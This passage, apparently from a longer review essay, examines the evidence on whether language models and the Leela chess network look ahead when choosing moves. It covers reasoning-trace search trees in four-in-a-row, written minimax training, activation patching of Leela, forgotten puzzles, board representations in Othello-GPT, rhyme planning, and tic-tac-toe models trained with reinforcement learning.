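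A gain from prompting is evidence about a single pass only if the model also answers immediately with just a move. Few of the gains in this section meet that condition. Greenblatt's results with filler and repeated questions do, and they show the same weights producing better immediate answers when the prompt changed. If a request to consider the opponent's replies had the same effect on new tic-tac-toe positions, the earlier mistakes could not be due to a limit of the architecture. It would still be unclear whether the better moves came from lookahead or from a rule of thumb that the request prompted the model to use. If the request did not help, that would prove less, because some untried prompt might have worked.

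*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of why models fail to recall facts, uses a design that would suit games. It tests each question with a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, using both greedy decoding and sampling for each. If the direct prompt gives the wrong tic-tac-toe move under greedy decoding but the right one much more often than chance under sampling, then the single pass computed something useful that greedy decoding didn't reveal. If only the chain-of-thought prompt succeeds, the model probably needs the written steps. The study also gives the model the first token of the correct answer as a hint, but this wouldn't work in tic-tac-toe, where the first token is usually the whole move.

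## Search written out in words, and whether models act on it

A model that reasons in writing can write out an entire search: a candidate move, the opponent's reply, an answer to that reply, then another candidate. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, describe such text as a search tree laid out in a line, in which the model extends a partial solution, abandons it when it fails and goes back to try another. But the search can improve play only if the model uses it to choose a move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen and colleagues tested whether models do this.

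### Turning reasoning into trees

Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row partly because it is probably much rarer in training text than chess. The board has four rows and nine columns. Players mark any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had used the game to study planning in people in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, and put the number of unfinished positions at about $1.2\times10^{16}$.

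The tournament had 27 entrants, with three models entered twice, at two levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. For 13 of the entrants, including GPT-5 and the Claude and Gemini models, the companies release only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, nearly all open-weight models. It uses 9,696 reasoning traces, each the full text a model wrote before one move.

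GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves that the model had explicitly considered. To check for errors, a person did the same for 140 traces. The two trees were identical in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. GPT-5 made more mistakes on deeper moves, but it added about as many moves as it missed, so it probably did not make the trees look shallower than they were.

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies across all 14 entrants. In the 140 traces, the person found 800 candidate first moves but only 186 replies to them, so the models never considered a reply to most candidates.

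Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for people, but they measured it differently, by fitting a search program to each person's moves and taking the length of the best line in the program's tree. They caution that the program often keeps searching after its decision has settled, and that players reported looking less far ahead. People may well look further ahead than these models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

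Entrants that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, wrote larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. When Chen and colleagues separated breadth (the number of candidate first moves) from depth, only breadth predicted the win rate. But there were only 14 data points, and breadth and depth tended to rise together, so this analysis can't rule out a modest benefit from depth.

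### Two ways to score the same tree

To find out whether the models used the deeper moves, Chen and colleagues compared rules for predicting a model's choice from its tree. All the rules start from a quick score $h(s)$ for a position $s$, based on how many twos, threes and fours in a row each side has and how close its pieces are to the centre. The value of a position where the opponent moves next is then

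$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\min_{s'}V(s'),$$

where the minimum is over the replies written in the trace. If the model moves next, a maximum replaces the minimum, and if the trace goes no further, the value is just $h(s)$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the full-tree rule, which is minimax over the written tree. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the short-sighted rule, which scores each candidate by the position right after it.

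Suppose O's reasoning in the tic-tac-toe position from the first section mentions three moves, with these made-up scores from O's point of view:

```
O plays 3             score  3
   X replies at 7     score −2
O plays 2             score  1
```

If O followed the short-sighted rule, it would compare the corner's 3 with the side square's 1 and play the corner, which loses. If O followed the full-tree rule, it would replace the corner's 3 with the −2 that follows X's reply, and play the side square. The written reasoning is the same in both cases, so the move shows whether O took X's reply into account.

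The short-sighted rule fitted better for all 13 entrants with enough usable trees. On turns where the two rules disagreed, it predicted the move correctly 1,236 times, compared with 512 for the full-tree rule. When Chen and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the data, it was near zero for every entrant. With a more general set of features in $h$, however, $\gamma$ was between 0.21 and 0.44 for three entrants, so a few models may have given the deeper moves some weight.

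When Chen and colleagues simulated players following each rule, the fitting method correctly told them apart for 12 of the 13 entrants. But a model might use its lookahead in a way that neither rule describes. In the example, the corner is scored after X's reply and the side square before any reply. The opponent's move usually makes a position look worse, so the full-tree rule tends to penalise the candidates that a model examined most closely. If models examine their favourite moves most closely, the rule will predict their choices badly even when they use the replies to check for danger.

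A model that fits the short-sighted rule well may still take the opponent into account, because the quick score counts the opponent's threats. The models that gave those threats more weight won more often. A player who sees three of the opponent's marks in a row can reject a move without writing down the reply that completes the line. The player might be using a rule of thumb or looking ahead internally, and the trees can't show which.

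### Removing parts of the reasoning

Editing the traces gives more direct evidence because it doesn't depend on a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues removed selected paragraphs from three models' traces and had each model choose again immediately after reading the edited text. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had labelled which candidate each paragraph concerned and how many plies ahead it looked.

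Every test removed the final statement of the decision so that the model couldn't copy it. Removing only that statement changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when more was removed.

| Also removed from the trace | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the most discussed alternative | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
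| Everything about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only the model's own first move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The models relied on what they had written about the chosen move, but the shallow paragraphs were nearly enough on their own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper text has a negligible effect on the decision.

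That conclusion may go too far, because the shallow paragraphs can include verdicts. A model might write out a long line of play and then add, in a new paragraph, that the move looks strong. The verdict mentions only the first move, so it would count as shallow even if the model had based it on the deeper line. The experiment shows that models seldom need the deeper text once the rest of the trace is complete. Testing whether the deeper text shaped the verdict would require deleting each line of play as soon as the model wrote it, then letting the model continue reasoning.

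When everything about the chosen move was removed from the written reasoning and the models had to answer without reasoning further, they still picked the same move in 40% to 68% of turns. The earlier paragraphs, which scan the board for threats, may have been enough to suggest the move, or the models may have found it in the forward pass.

### Why the forward pass isn't the whole explanation

Some readers explain lost games by the limited number of steps in a forward pass. Written reasoning should largely overcome that limit. If Chen and colleagues are right, their models wrote down the opponent's replies and still chose moves as if they had not. Using a reply already in the text takes far fewer successive steps than working it out internally, and the models could also have written out the comparison between moves, so a shortage of steps can't be the whole cause. Schmied and colleagues found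 a similar failure in Gemma, which often worked out the right button in writing and then pressed another.

Chen and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Attention may fail to combine values scattered across a long trace. The models may have learned to judge moves by the most striking threats instead of by minimax. Or they may discount distant positions because they often predict them wrongly, which would be sensible, since errors add up over a long line.

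The results come from one game and from models released no later than 2025, and they exclude most of the leading proprietary models of the time. They therefore don't show that language models in general ignore their written lookahead. A trace may also omit some of the computation behind a move, so a model that writes a shallow tree may still have looked further ahead internally.

### A model trained to write out minimax

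Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer that writes out a search and follows it. They call this "internal search" because no outside program controls it, but it isn't internal in the sense used here, because the search is in the model's output and not only in its activations.

The model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini models, but it trained only on game data in text form. The data covered chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, with 3.1 billion positions for ordinary chess. For each position, the model learned to list the legal moves and the chance of winning after each, as estimated by Stockfish in chess and by similar programs in the other games. It also learned to write the board after a move. Every square was a separate token, which avoids many of the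 notation problems described earlier. On randomly generated chess boards unlike any in real games, it wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time.

To teach the model to search, Schultz and colleagues built minimax trees of up to three plies beyond the first evaluation, using Stockfish's scores, and wrote them out as text. They then continued training the model on a mixture of 40% written searches and 60% data of the original kind. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each position and how many plies to search.

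In one example, it is Black's turn and the prompt asks for three candidate moves and one ply of replies. The model first estimates Black's winning chances after each one. It then writes out each resulting board, finds White's best reply, and subtracts White's chances from 1 to get a new value for Black.

| Black's move | First estimate | White's best reply | White's chances | Value after search |
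|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to d6 | 0.55 | Queen takes queen | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Queen takes on g6 | 0.52 | Knight to f4 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Rook to e2 | 0.50 | Knight to f4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Black's best move is queen to d6 according to the first estimates. After the search, the model switches to taking on g6, the only winning move. The deeper part of the written tree determines the choice here, as in the full-tree rule.

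On 5,980 positions from real games, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. Its chess also improved as the search got larger, but not by much. Without searching, it had an Elo rating of 2875. In the first version of *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, the chart for written search runs only from 2870 to 2930, so the gain was at most about 60 points. A player 60 points stronger would expect to score about 59% against the weaker one. The model without search was already very strong, and its estimates came from Stockfish's own searches, which probably left little for one or two extra plies to add. (It also wrote out a value for each legal move before choosing, so its rating isn't a measure of a single forward pass.)

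A larger search added much more. An outside program running Monte Carlo tree search with the same network's estimates raised the chess rating from 2923 to 2988 with 100 simulations and to 3209 with 2,000. The starting rating is 2923 rather than 2875 because this version averaged over the network's possible values for each move. In Connect Four, the same method added at least 244 points. Schultz and colleagues did not report results for written search in Connect Four, so it is unclear how much of that gain the model could have achieved by itself.

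This model also produces one token at a time, so autoregressive output doesn't prevent a transformer from acting on a search it has written. The most likely reason for the difference is training. Each search example ended with the move that minimax selects from the written tree, so a model that ignored the replies would often have predicted the wrong move. Training that rewards only the final result does much less to make a model use every line it writes. Chen and colleagues therefore propose rewarding models for using deep lookahead.

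## Future moves represented inside a chess network

When a network picks its move in a single forward pass, any lookahead happens in its activations, so researchers can't check it line by line as they could a written search. They have to alter the activations to find out what the choice depends on, and they have done this most thoroughly with the policy network of Leela Chess Zero.

### How Leela turns a board into a move

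Leela's policy network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 109 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Sandmann and colleagues give the same network's size as about 95 million. Each of the 64 squares has its own vector of 768 numbers. At the input, this vector encodes the piece on the square and a few general facts, such as castling rights. It also encodes which squares some chess piece could reach from there in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the board's geometry from examples.

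Each layer has 24 attention heads that move information between squares. Each head performs attention with its own weights, so different heads can learn to pass on different information.

The output stage computes two new vectors for each square, $a_s$ for the square as the start of a move and $b_t$ for the square as its end. The score of a move from $s$ to $t$ is

$$\text{score}(s\to t)=a_s^\top b_t .$$

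Software then discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores to probabilities. A move's score depends only on the final vectors of its starting and destination squares. If a knight move is good because of a later rook move elsewhere on the board, information about the rook move has to reach one of the knight's two squares by the end of the last layer.

Leela's developers trained this network to imitate tree search. For each position in the training games, a search guided by an earlier network explored many lines, and the new network was trained to predict the share of the search's visits that went to each legal move. The training target does not include the later moves in those lines. If the network represents later moves, it does so because that helps it predict the search's results.

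### A knight sacrifice

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on information about h4, even though no piece will land there until the third ply.

Testing this with activation patching requires a second board on which the knight move no longer works. A program tried a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the output of a much weaker network, so that the two boards differed in a way a weak player would overlook. In the example, the change was on h6.

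Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original board, replaced one square's vector after one layer with the vector from the altered board, and let the pass continue. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the right move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In the example, the effect was largest at the altered square h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers.

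The same sequence appeared on average across all the puzzles. After layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands cut the log odds by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 other squares in each position cut them by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. The 0.55 figure overstates the effect of a typical other square, because it uses the largest of the 61 effects in each position.

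Patching shows that the network uses information stored at h4, but not what that information is. Two further experiments suggest that it is more likely to be a future move than a fact about the current board, such as whether a black piece guards h4.

One experiment traced how the information travels. An attention head has $64\times64=4{,}096$ weights, one for each pair of squares. In head 12 of layer 12, Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first's (h4 to g6 in the example). This lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the information probably takes other routes too.

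Other heads seem to work out what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the network's 360 heads attend along the paths of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third ply was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from attending to the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. They used only puzzles longer than three plies, where the third ply still has consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking a different piece's heads, or blocking attention to a random square, had little effect. No rook stands on the landing square yet, so the result suggests that the network is computing what a rook there would do.

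The last experiment used a probe. Given the first ply's landing square $t_1$, it estimates where the third ply lands:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\,h_{t_1}\big),$$

where $h_y$ is the vector of square $y$ after some layer, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe is not working out the move from the bare position by itself.

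Hanna and Ameisen's warning about probes applies less here than usual, because the patching experiments show that the network uses what is stored on the same squares. The probe's 92% accuracy still comes from favourable conditions, since the probe receives the first move and these puzzles have only one good continuation.

### What the choice of puzzles limits

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles on Lichess and kept 22,500, or 2.5%. Each puzzle had to pass three filters:

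- The weaker network gives no more than 10% to any of the player's winning moves.
- Leela gives at least 50% to each of them.
- The weaker network gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

The first filter removes puzzles that simple patterns can solve, though Leela may have learned subtler patterns than a network with 390,000 parameters. The second limits the results to puzzles that Leela solves. The third keeps only lines in which the opponent's reply is fairly obvious, because otherwise nobody could predict the third ply well.

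Filtering also left mostly sacrifices. The first two plies land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, up from 47% before filtering. In the remaining 17%, the effects were generally weaker, and the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together, so this pathway may be specialised for sacrifices.

These filters are appropriate for showing that Leela can look ahead, since that requires only some positions where it clearly does. But results from the filtered positions don't establish how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary ones, where good general judgement may be enough.

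### Up to the seventh ply

Cruz sorted puzzles by giving each ply a digit, with the same digit for plies that land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because its first two plies land on one square and its third lands on another. Leela handles these types differently. Head 12 of layer 12 is the most important head in 112 puzzles, but two other heads matter more in 111 puzzles, where all three plies land on one square. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head matters much.

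The fifth ply strongly affects the first move in 11223 puzzles but has almost no effect on it in 11233 puzzles. Cruz used 2,200 longer puzzles to test the seventh ply. A probe located that ply's landing square with low accuracy, though better than a probe on a random network did, and Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is close to the network's limit. "Seven moves ahead" counts both sides' moves, including the present one, so the seventh ply is the player's own fourth move.

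The head that carries information back from the third ply also carries it back from the fifth and seventh when the squares form the same pattern. This sharing would be less likely if the network had simply memorised a collection of combinations. Even so, Cruz says the experiments cannot determine whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

Under the definition used here, the network is looking ahead if it represents the later rook move and its choice of the knight move depends on that representation, even if it finds the rook move by recognising a pattern. But how it finds the rook move does affect how far the skill would extend to unfamiliar positions.

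A result from another network slightly supports the pattern-matching side. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes their skill rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the influential attention heads deeper, by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer for moves that fork the king and queen. Longer checkmates did not show a larger shift, although one might expect them to if a stronger setting calculated further ahead layer by layer. Compared with the next-best move, the extra shift was 0.15 of a layer for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. But this measures how the skill setting moves the computation, not where the network calculates each ply.

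### Whether following one line counts as search

Some chess players accept these findings but object to calling this search. In the full Leela engine, a separate program compares the alternatives, and the network only has to suggest promising moves. Because the network was trained on the results of many searches, it may have learned to recognise the start of a strong line, much as a player recognises a familiar combination at a glance. Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line of play, so their results can't rule this out.

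One could argue that following a line of future moves would be pointless unless the network compared the result with something else. That makes comparison likely, but it isn't evidence that the network makes one.

Even if the objection is right, it doesn't show that transformers lack lookahead, because lookahead requires considering only one line of play. One line is also enough to reject the losing corner in the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, where X's reply is forced, as in the chess puzzles.

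The objection does count against the stronger claim that the network searches. Cruz tested that claim with 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about equally between two first moves. Each first move had its own follow-up, and all four moves landed on different squares. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, so Leela's choice depended on later moves in both lines.

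Some of this effect is arithmetic, because probabilities add up to 100% and lowering one leading candidate's probability raises the other's. The network may process the two lines separately, with no comparison between them until the output stage turns scores into probabilities.

A newer Leela network called BT4 seems to work in roughly that way. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its activations down into features that each respond to something fairly specific, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. For the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each move. On average, about 13 features appeared on both lists, or 7% of all the features listed. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, switching off a feature changed later features for the same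 move by 67% on average, and those for the other move by 2%.

Evaluating several lines side by side and choosing the best is a simple kind of search as defined here. Minimax would also require comparing the opponent's replies, and there is little evidence that the network does this. When the reply lands on a square not shared with the other moves, neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that patching that square had much direct effect, although Cruz could locate the reply with a probe. This test may not detect the network's use of replies, because hiding the opponent's best reply would, if anything, make the player's move look better, so the log odds of that move need not fall. Testing for minimax would require positions with two plausible replies, only one of which refutes the move.

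### Forgotten puzzles

These results all concern puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied its failures by reading out a move after every layer. For each read-out, they switched off everything that the later layers add, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and passed the result to the normal output stage. Tournaments between these read-outs gave the following ratings.

| Read-out after | Rating |
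|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The last layers add most of the playing strength but also lose some solutions that earlier layers had. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move is the top choice after some middle layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required Leela to play the rest of the solution correctly after being given the first move.

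In one of these puzzles, Black wins by giving up a rook to capture on g4 with check. This move had a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the final output. Two rook moves that give up no material had higher final probabilities, 40% and 23%, although they lead only to roughly equal positions.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

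A middle layer could pick the right move just because it is a capture or a check. Early layers favour captures and later ones favour checks, and most of these solutions are captures, checks or both. The rook capture on g4 was already the top choice after layer 4, where the read-out plays at a rating of about 900. In such a case, the "forgotten" solution may have been a lucky guess.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third ply again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe located it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They counted lookahead as present if patching that square (or the landing squares of later plies) did more damage than 95% of patches on random squares. By this measure, lookahead was present in 86% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

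The researchers tested whether the solution depended on lookahead in 2,068 puzzles where lookahead was present and the right move still led after layer 13. When they cut the single weight in head 12 of layer 12, the right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other weights in that head. Cutting the corresponding weight in a second head too raised the share to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a comparable control. These figures are lower bounds because information can also travel by other routes. Lookahead contributed to the solution in a good part of the forgotten puzzles, and the network may have solved the rest by luck.

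### A preference for safe play

In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is still ranked first after the last attention step, so it loses that rank in the feed-forward network that follows in layer 14, the final layer.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from an old version of Stockfish for things like king safety and threats. For a score $c$, they computed the average change that the moves preferred at layer $\ell$ would bring about:

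$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(mP)-c(P)\big],$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer and $mP$ is the position it leads to. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Changing the activations after layer 13 in the direction that gives the opponent's threats less weight recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

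Recovering a puzzle in this way doesn't prove that the network had already represented its solution. Puzzle solutions are usually aggressive, so any change that makes the network play more aggressively should help. In the general set, the change also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62% of the forgotten ones. The difference between those two figures is better evidence than the 71.7%.

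Leela also underestimates the player's chances in these winning positions. A second output of the network estimates the result of the game. In forgotten puzzles it gives the player an average winning chance of 22%, compared with 63% in solved ones. After the right move is played, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 76%. The middle layers often represent the winning move even when the network's estimate of the result is too low.

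When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the right move, so the targets don't explain the forgetting. They think the network's caution helps it in the positions it trained on and carries over to rare positions where caution is wrong. The full engine, which searches before it moves, finds the lost solutions again given enough time.

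Sandmann and colleagues also saw forgetting in four other Leela networks. Lin and colleagues, using a different method, describe a related failure in BT4. White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move 29% and a pawn capture 36%. Removing White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move to 92%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that represents it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. This is only one position, but on a scoresheet it would be a missed mate in one, which looks like a complete absence of lookahead.

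### Wrong moves by a player that looks ahead

Leela's final output is wrong in 27% of the 32,249 forgotten and solved puzzles. The tests detected lookahead in most of the forgotten puzzles they covered, though someone who scored only the moves might attribute all of the errors to missing lookahead. If a player that looks ahead still makes many wrong moves, each wrong move is only weak evidence that lookahead is missing.

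The 27% isn't a general error rate, because it covers only puzzles that at least one layer solved, and puzzles are unusually likely to involve a choice between a bold winning move and a cautious alternative.

Caution can't explain a losing corner move in tic-tac-toe either, because the corner and the side square both threaten to complete a line, so neither is a quiet move. If a language model found the side square internally but didn't play it, some other learned preference would have to be responsible, such as a habit of taking corners. One way to check for this would be to read out the model's layers on that position.

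### From Leela to language models

Jenner and colleagues write that their results "certainly don't allow immediate conclusions" about large language models. But the results do rule out the argument that a fixed number of layers makes lookahead impossible, because Leela does some lookahead in a single pass through fifteen layers of attention and small networks. Language models differ from Leela in several other ways, some of which matter more than others.

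Leela receives the board as one token per square, with the geometry built in. A language model has to work out the position from text before it can look ahead, which uses some of its layers. It can also choose an illegal move, whereas software removes illegal moves from Leela's options.

Attention runs in both directions in Leela but only backward in a typical language model. Suppose a language model reads the knight puzzle in FEN, which lists the board from the eighth rank down to the first, so g6 comes before h4. The activations at g6 then cannot contain information from h4, and the pathway that Jenner and colleagues found in head 12 of layer 12 could not exist in that form. The model would have to combine information from the two squares at a later token, such as the one just before its answer. This is possible in principle, since Frydenlund proved that a left-to-right transformer can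 represent a solution to the path-star task. Writing the board twice would also help, because g6 in the second copy can attend to h4 in the first.

Leela and language models probably differ most in their training. Leela learned to predict the results of tree searches in huge numbers of chess positions, which directly rewards lookahead. A language model learns mostly from text, where the recorded move may be a blunder and chess is a tiny part of what it has to predict. The findings from Leela are therefore weak evidence about whether ordinary language-model training produces lookahead, and even weaker for games that appear rarely in the text. Jenner and colleagues add that chess may favour lookahead unusually strongly.

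Leela scores every complete move at once, while an autoregressive language model chooses each token in a separate forward pass. This is the least important difference between them, because lookahead could happen in any of those passes.

Forgetting could occur in language models too. Sandmann and colleagues argue that any network trained on a broad range of data learns preferences that are right on average, and that late layers can apply these preferences over a correct computation. They point to earlier studies of language models in which a middle layer had the right answer and later layers replaced it, for instance when the prompt included false examples. In Leela's case, the surrounding search program corrects many of these errors before the engine moves. A language model that answers immediately has no such program, so it would play the wrong move.

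## What language models represent when they play

Lookahead has to start from the current position, and small language models trained on nothing but lists of moves do learn to represent it.

### A board built from moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs, and it learned to continue a list with a legal move. The model never received a board or the rules, yet probes could extract the position from its activations. The researchers then edited the activations to represent a different board. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the one produced by the listed moves.

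At first, nonlinear probes recovered the board from Othello-GPT's activations better than linear ones did. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains this by the probes' labels, which marked discs as black or white, whereas the model represents them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. With matching labels, linear probes can extract the board, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to edit the model's representation of it.

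Models trained on human chess games represent the board too. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained one on 94 million games. After White moved a pawn to e4 and Black moved one to d5, the model gave a probability of 76% to White's pawn capturing Black's. They then edited the model's activations to represent Black's pawns on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, a position in which White's e4 pawn has no legal move. After the edit, the model gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and a higher probability to moving another. In a larger test, they erased the piece the model was about to move from its activations. About 88% of the probability then went to moves that were legal without that piece, compared with 41% without the edit.

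These experiments show that the models represent and use the current position, but they did not test whether the models also represent future moves. Lookahead would not improve Othello-GPT's predictions. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, which requires knowing only the current board.

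A model trained on human games can also improve its predictions by estimating how good the players are. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a chess model estimates player skill, and that adding a skill vector to its activations, without changing its weights, raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. This supports one of Carlini's explanations for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's weak play after absurd openings, that the model predicts weak moves because the players seem weak.

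### Choosing the rhyme before the line

The best-known evidence that a language model represents something it has not yet written comes from rhyming poetry. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote a second line about a starving rabbit. They broke its activations down into features and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

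*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes a test of whether the model used these features. The researchers suppressed both and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the ending only when done at the line break. Across 25 poems, injecting a word's feature made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme changed as well.

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two kinds of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word when the time comes. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. Only backward planning counts as lookahead, because the model uses the future word to choose the present one.

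Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models writing couplets represented the rhyme sound they needed but did little to lead up to it. They changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, the models attended back to the end of the first and retrieved the rhyme sound.

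This may explain why other studies of rhyme seem to disagree. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes find information about the coming rhyme mainly at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. Injecting a word there made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. But the last word of the first line was still in the context, and a model could choose a rhyme by attending to that word, without a plan at the line break.

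At least one autoregressive language model can look ahead several words, though not every time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Planning a rhyme is easier than planning in a game because the model writes every word of the line itself, while in a game an opponent makes every second move and tries to block the plan. In the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, O could pick the diagonal 3, 5, 7 as its goal and play 3, just as Haiku picks "rabbit" and writes toward it. X then takes 7, which blocks the diagonal and wins the game.

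### Tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* takes the closest look at what language models represent in tic-tac-toe. Nagar and Tan trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models received single positions, wrote some reasoning and named a move. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for moves that were legal, correctly formatted and best according to minimax.

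After training, the three models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, compared with 0.4% to 8% before. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly learned to choose good moves. In positions with at least five legal moves, where a random choice is a best move 39% of the time, it scored 64%, while the other two models scored 33% and 32%. Qwen2.5-1.5B later played whole games with 77% optimal moves.

The model had not simply memorised answers. When Nagar and Tan kept some positions out of training, along with all their rotations and reflections, the model scored 72% on them and 73% on the positions it had trained on. But its skill depended on the notation. Accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a grid instead of describing it row by row. Replacing X and O with random characters reduced accuracy less. The model chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of the same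 board only about 57% of the time.

Nagar and Tan examined the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They arranged all 5,478 positions by these features and measured how well the main axis of the arrangement separated positions with different properties. They used an F-statistic, which is larger when groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group. The table shows the results for a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

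| Property of the position | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as "must block" | 82 | 194 |
| Same board up to rotation or reflection | 26 | 12 |

Features for the turn and the stage of the game dominate, while those for strategy and symmetry stay weak. Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the model rely more on cues already in the prompt and did not give it new strategic concepts. They suggest this is because the reward depends on the move and not on how the model found it, and because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation on each token, which may favour extracting information over searching.

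### What the weak strategic features show

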